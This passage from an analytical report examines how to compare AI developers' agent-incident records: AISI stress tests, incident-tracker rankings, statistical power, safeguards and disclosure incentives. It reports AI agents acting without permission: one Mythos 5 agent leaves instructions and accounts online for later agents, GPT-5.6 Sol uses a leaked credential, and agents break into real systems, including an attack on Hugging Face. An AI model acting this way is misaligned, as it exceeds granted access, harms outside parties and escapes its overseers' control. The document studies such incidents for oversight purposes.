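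Exposure explains little of the difference. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally risky, Mythos 5 would have had a 55% chance of producing the worse incident, because it had 43 of their 78 runs. That is much closer to even than the 10/11 chance that made B's worst loss so uninformative. Detection was also more equal than in the developers' own disclosures, because AISI searched all the runs after it discovered the problem.

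If all the runs were independent, a difference as large as nine runs against one would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But AISI says the actions came mostly from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. That agent left instructions and accounts online, which later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public, so its one run wasn't independent of the others.

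Suppose that only three of the nine Mythos 5 runs misbehaved independently, and the other six followed their example. The comparison would then be three runs against one, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 60% of the time. AISI's runs are therefore good evidence of what Mythos 5 can do without permission, but much weaker evidence that it acts without permission more often than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

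The five models with no unsanctioned actions averaged about nine runs each. A model with Mythos 5's rate of 21% would have a 12% chance of completing nine runs without an unsanctioned action, so a clean result for any one of the five shows very little. They may also have been less capable of such actions, which would make them safer in this test but wouldn't show that they were better behaved.

Even the shared conditions varied between runs. AISI compared an old simulated network with a new one, and a mistake in some of the instructions led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the problem without going beyond its limits. If Mythos 5 received a larger share of those instructions, part of the difference would be due to the test. The mistake can't explain all the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions.

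### Rankings from public databases

Journalists and buyers are more likely to see a ranking of developers than the details of a test. MIT's incident tracker shows which developers people have linked to the most incidents and lets readers view those incidents by severity. Among the frequently reported developers, OpenAI has the largest share of incidents at 14%, followed by Meta at 10%.

The developer is unknown in almost half of the reported incidents. The gap between OpenAI and Meta is only four percentage points, so identifying the developer in even a small share of those incidents could reverse their order. Those incidents are also unlikely to be a random sample, because journalists can easily name ChatGPT but may not know which company built the model inside a bank's customer-service program.

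OpenAI's count rose sharply in 2023, after it launched ChatGPT. The tracker doesn't measure exposure, so growth in use alone could explain the rise. MIT also finds that OpenAI's share of incidents with a substantial effect on national security has risen every year since 2021. That share could have risen because OpenAI's incidents became more common, other developers' incidents became less common, or reporters paid more attention to OpenAI.

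Ranking developers by their worst incidents wouldn't be an improvement, because the ranking would have the same problems as well as any errors in the severity ratings. Someone would also have to assign incidents that could belong to more than one organization. AISI's ten runs could count as one incident for Anthropic and another for OpenAI, or as a single incident for AISI, which designed the test and allowed internet access. Irregular's mistakes are also difficult to assign.

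These rankings are still useful for finding incidents and seeing which companies attract reports, but they don't support the claim that OpenAI's systems are more dangerous than Meta's.

### What a fair comparison needs

AISI's runs had several features that the developers' disclosures lacked.

| Requirement | Developers' disclosures | AISI's runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same definition of an incident | Each developer chose its own | Yes |
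| Known exposure for each model | Only in part | Yes for two models |
| Equal detection | No | Similar, since AISI reviewed all the runs |
| Matched versions, tasks and safeguards | No | Close, apart from faulty instructions in some runs |
| Useful intervals | Too few incidents | Wide, and too narrow if runs affect one another |

Matching the safeguards means deciding whether to compare models with or without them. AISI switched off the hacking filters to measure what the underlying models could do, but customers use models with the filters on. Suppose that model X misbehaves in 20% of unprotected runs and its safeguards stop 99.9% of that misbehavior, while model Y misbehaves in 3% and its safeguards stop 95%. Y is the more dangerous product even though X is the more dangerous model, because misbehavior gets through in 0.15% of Y's runs and only 0.02% of X's. Testers could avoid this confusion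 by publishing results both with and without safeguards.

The versions compared also have to be at the same stage of development. OpenAI's internal research model was never released, and one of Anthropic's three incidents also involved an unreleased model. Comparing one developer's experimental model with another's public product would mostly measure how early in development each was observed. Pooling all of a developer's versions into one record wouldn't solve this.

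Tests by outsiders aren't necessarily comparable with one another either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 reached the internet by mistake in Irregular's test but with AISI's permission in the British one. Combining the results would make the record larger but wouldn't clarify the conditions under which the model was tested.

The number of runs needed to compare two developers depends on how often incidents happen. Suppose one developer's agents cause one incident in every 47,000 runs, as Anthropic's did, and another's cause incidents twice as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, we would need about 23 incidents from the safer developer and 45 from the other. That would take about 1.1 million comparable runs from each, nearly eight times as many as Anthropic reviewed.

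A stress test like AISI's needs far fewer runs because it makes misbehaviour more common. If one model misbehaves in 10% of runs and another in 20%, about 200 runs of each would be enough to tell them apart. The tester would have to keep the runs independent by preventing agents from leaving anything behind for agents in other runs to find. The result wouldn't show which model causes more harm in ordinary use. But 200 carefully matched runs of each model could be more informative for comparing developers than all the disclosures of July and August 2026.

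Both calculations concern how often agents misbehave. Comparing how severe their worst incidents are likely to be would also require enough severe cases from each developer to estimate the tail of its severity distribution, and the 2026 disclosures contain only a handful from any one developer.

### The objection that disclosure punishes candour

Ranking developers by disclosed incidents gives them a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic would have had a cleaner record if it had never reviewed its old runs, because the victims it got in touch with hadn't noticed the attacks. Suppose another developer had three incidents in the same number of runs but reviewed only a tenth of the runs. It would have a 73% chance of finding no incidents. If it found none, anyone comparing the two disclosures would prefer it to Anthropic, even though it had searched less.

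More thorough accounts can also make an incident look worse. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood more than a thousand transcripts, and the resulting report raised the count of agents from one or two to 700. A company that had denied outsiders access might still have a much lower published count.

The argument has limits as a defence of OpenAI. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, so OpenAI's silence wouldn't have kept the attack secret. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the METR report, although the researchers said they had noted any removals that were important to their conclusions. Forlini adds that OpenAI hasn't published the instructions it gave its agents.

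Legal consequences may also discourage disclosure. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena over the attack and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents. OpenAI's openness may not have caused this, since the attack was already public, but other companies may conclude that detailed reports are risky.

Requiring every developer to disclose incidents would reduce this disadvantage. In a letter about Meta's incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. But a developer that never searches its runs has nothing to disclose, so developers would also have to review similar runs in similar ways and publish how many they checked, including when they found nothing.

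The worst incident is still relevant. A single well-documented attack refutes the claim that a model can't or won't attack outsiders, however the developer found it and however many harmless runs there were. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and AISI describes what it saw as possible, sustained and new. These conclusions don't require a measure of exposure, because they are about whether such behaviour can happen rather than how often it does.

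They also apply to developers other than the one that made the disclosure. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke into real systems when they had the opportunity during a test, and OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar capabilities soon. A developer with no disclosed break-in therefore has reason to take the Hugging Face attack as a warning about its own agents, especially if it hasn't searched their past runs.
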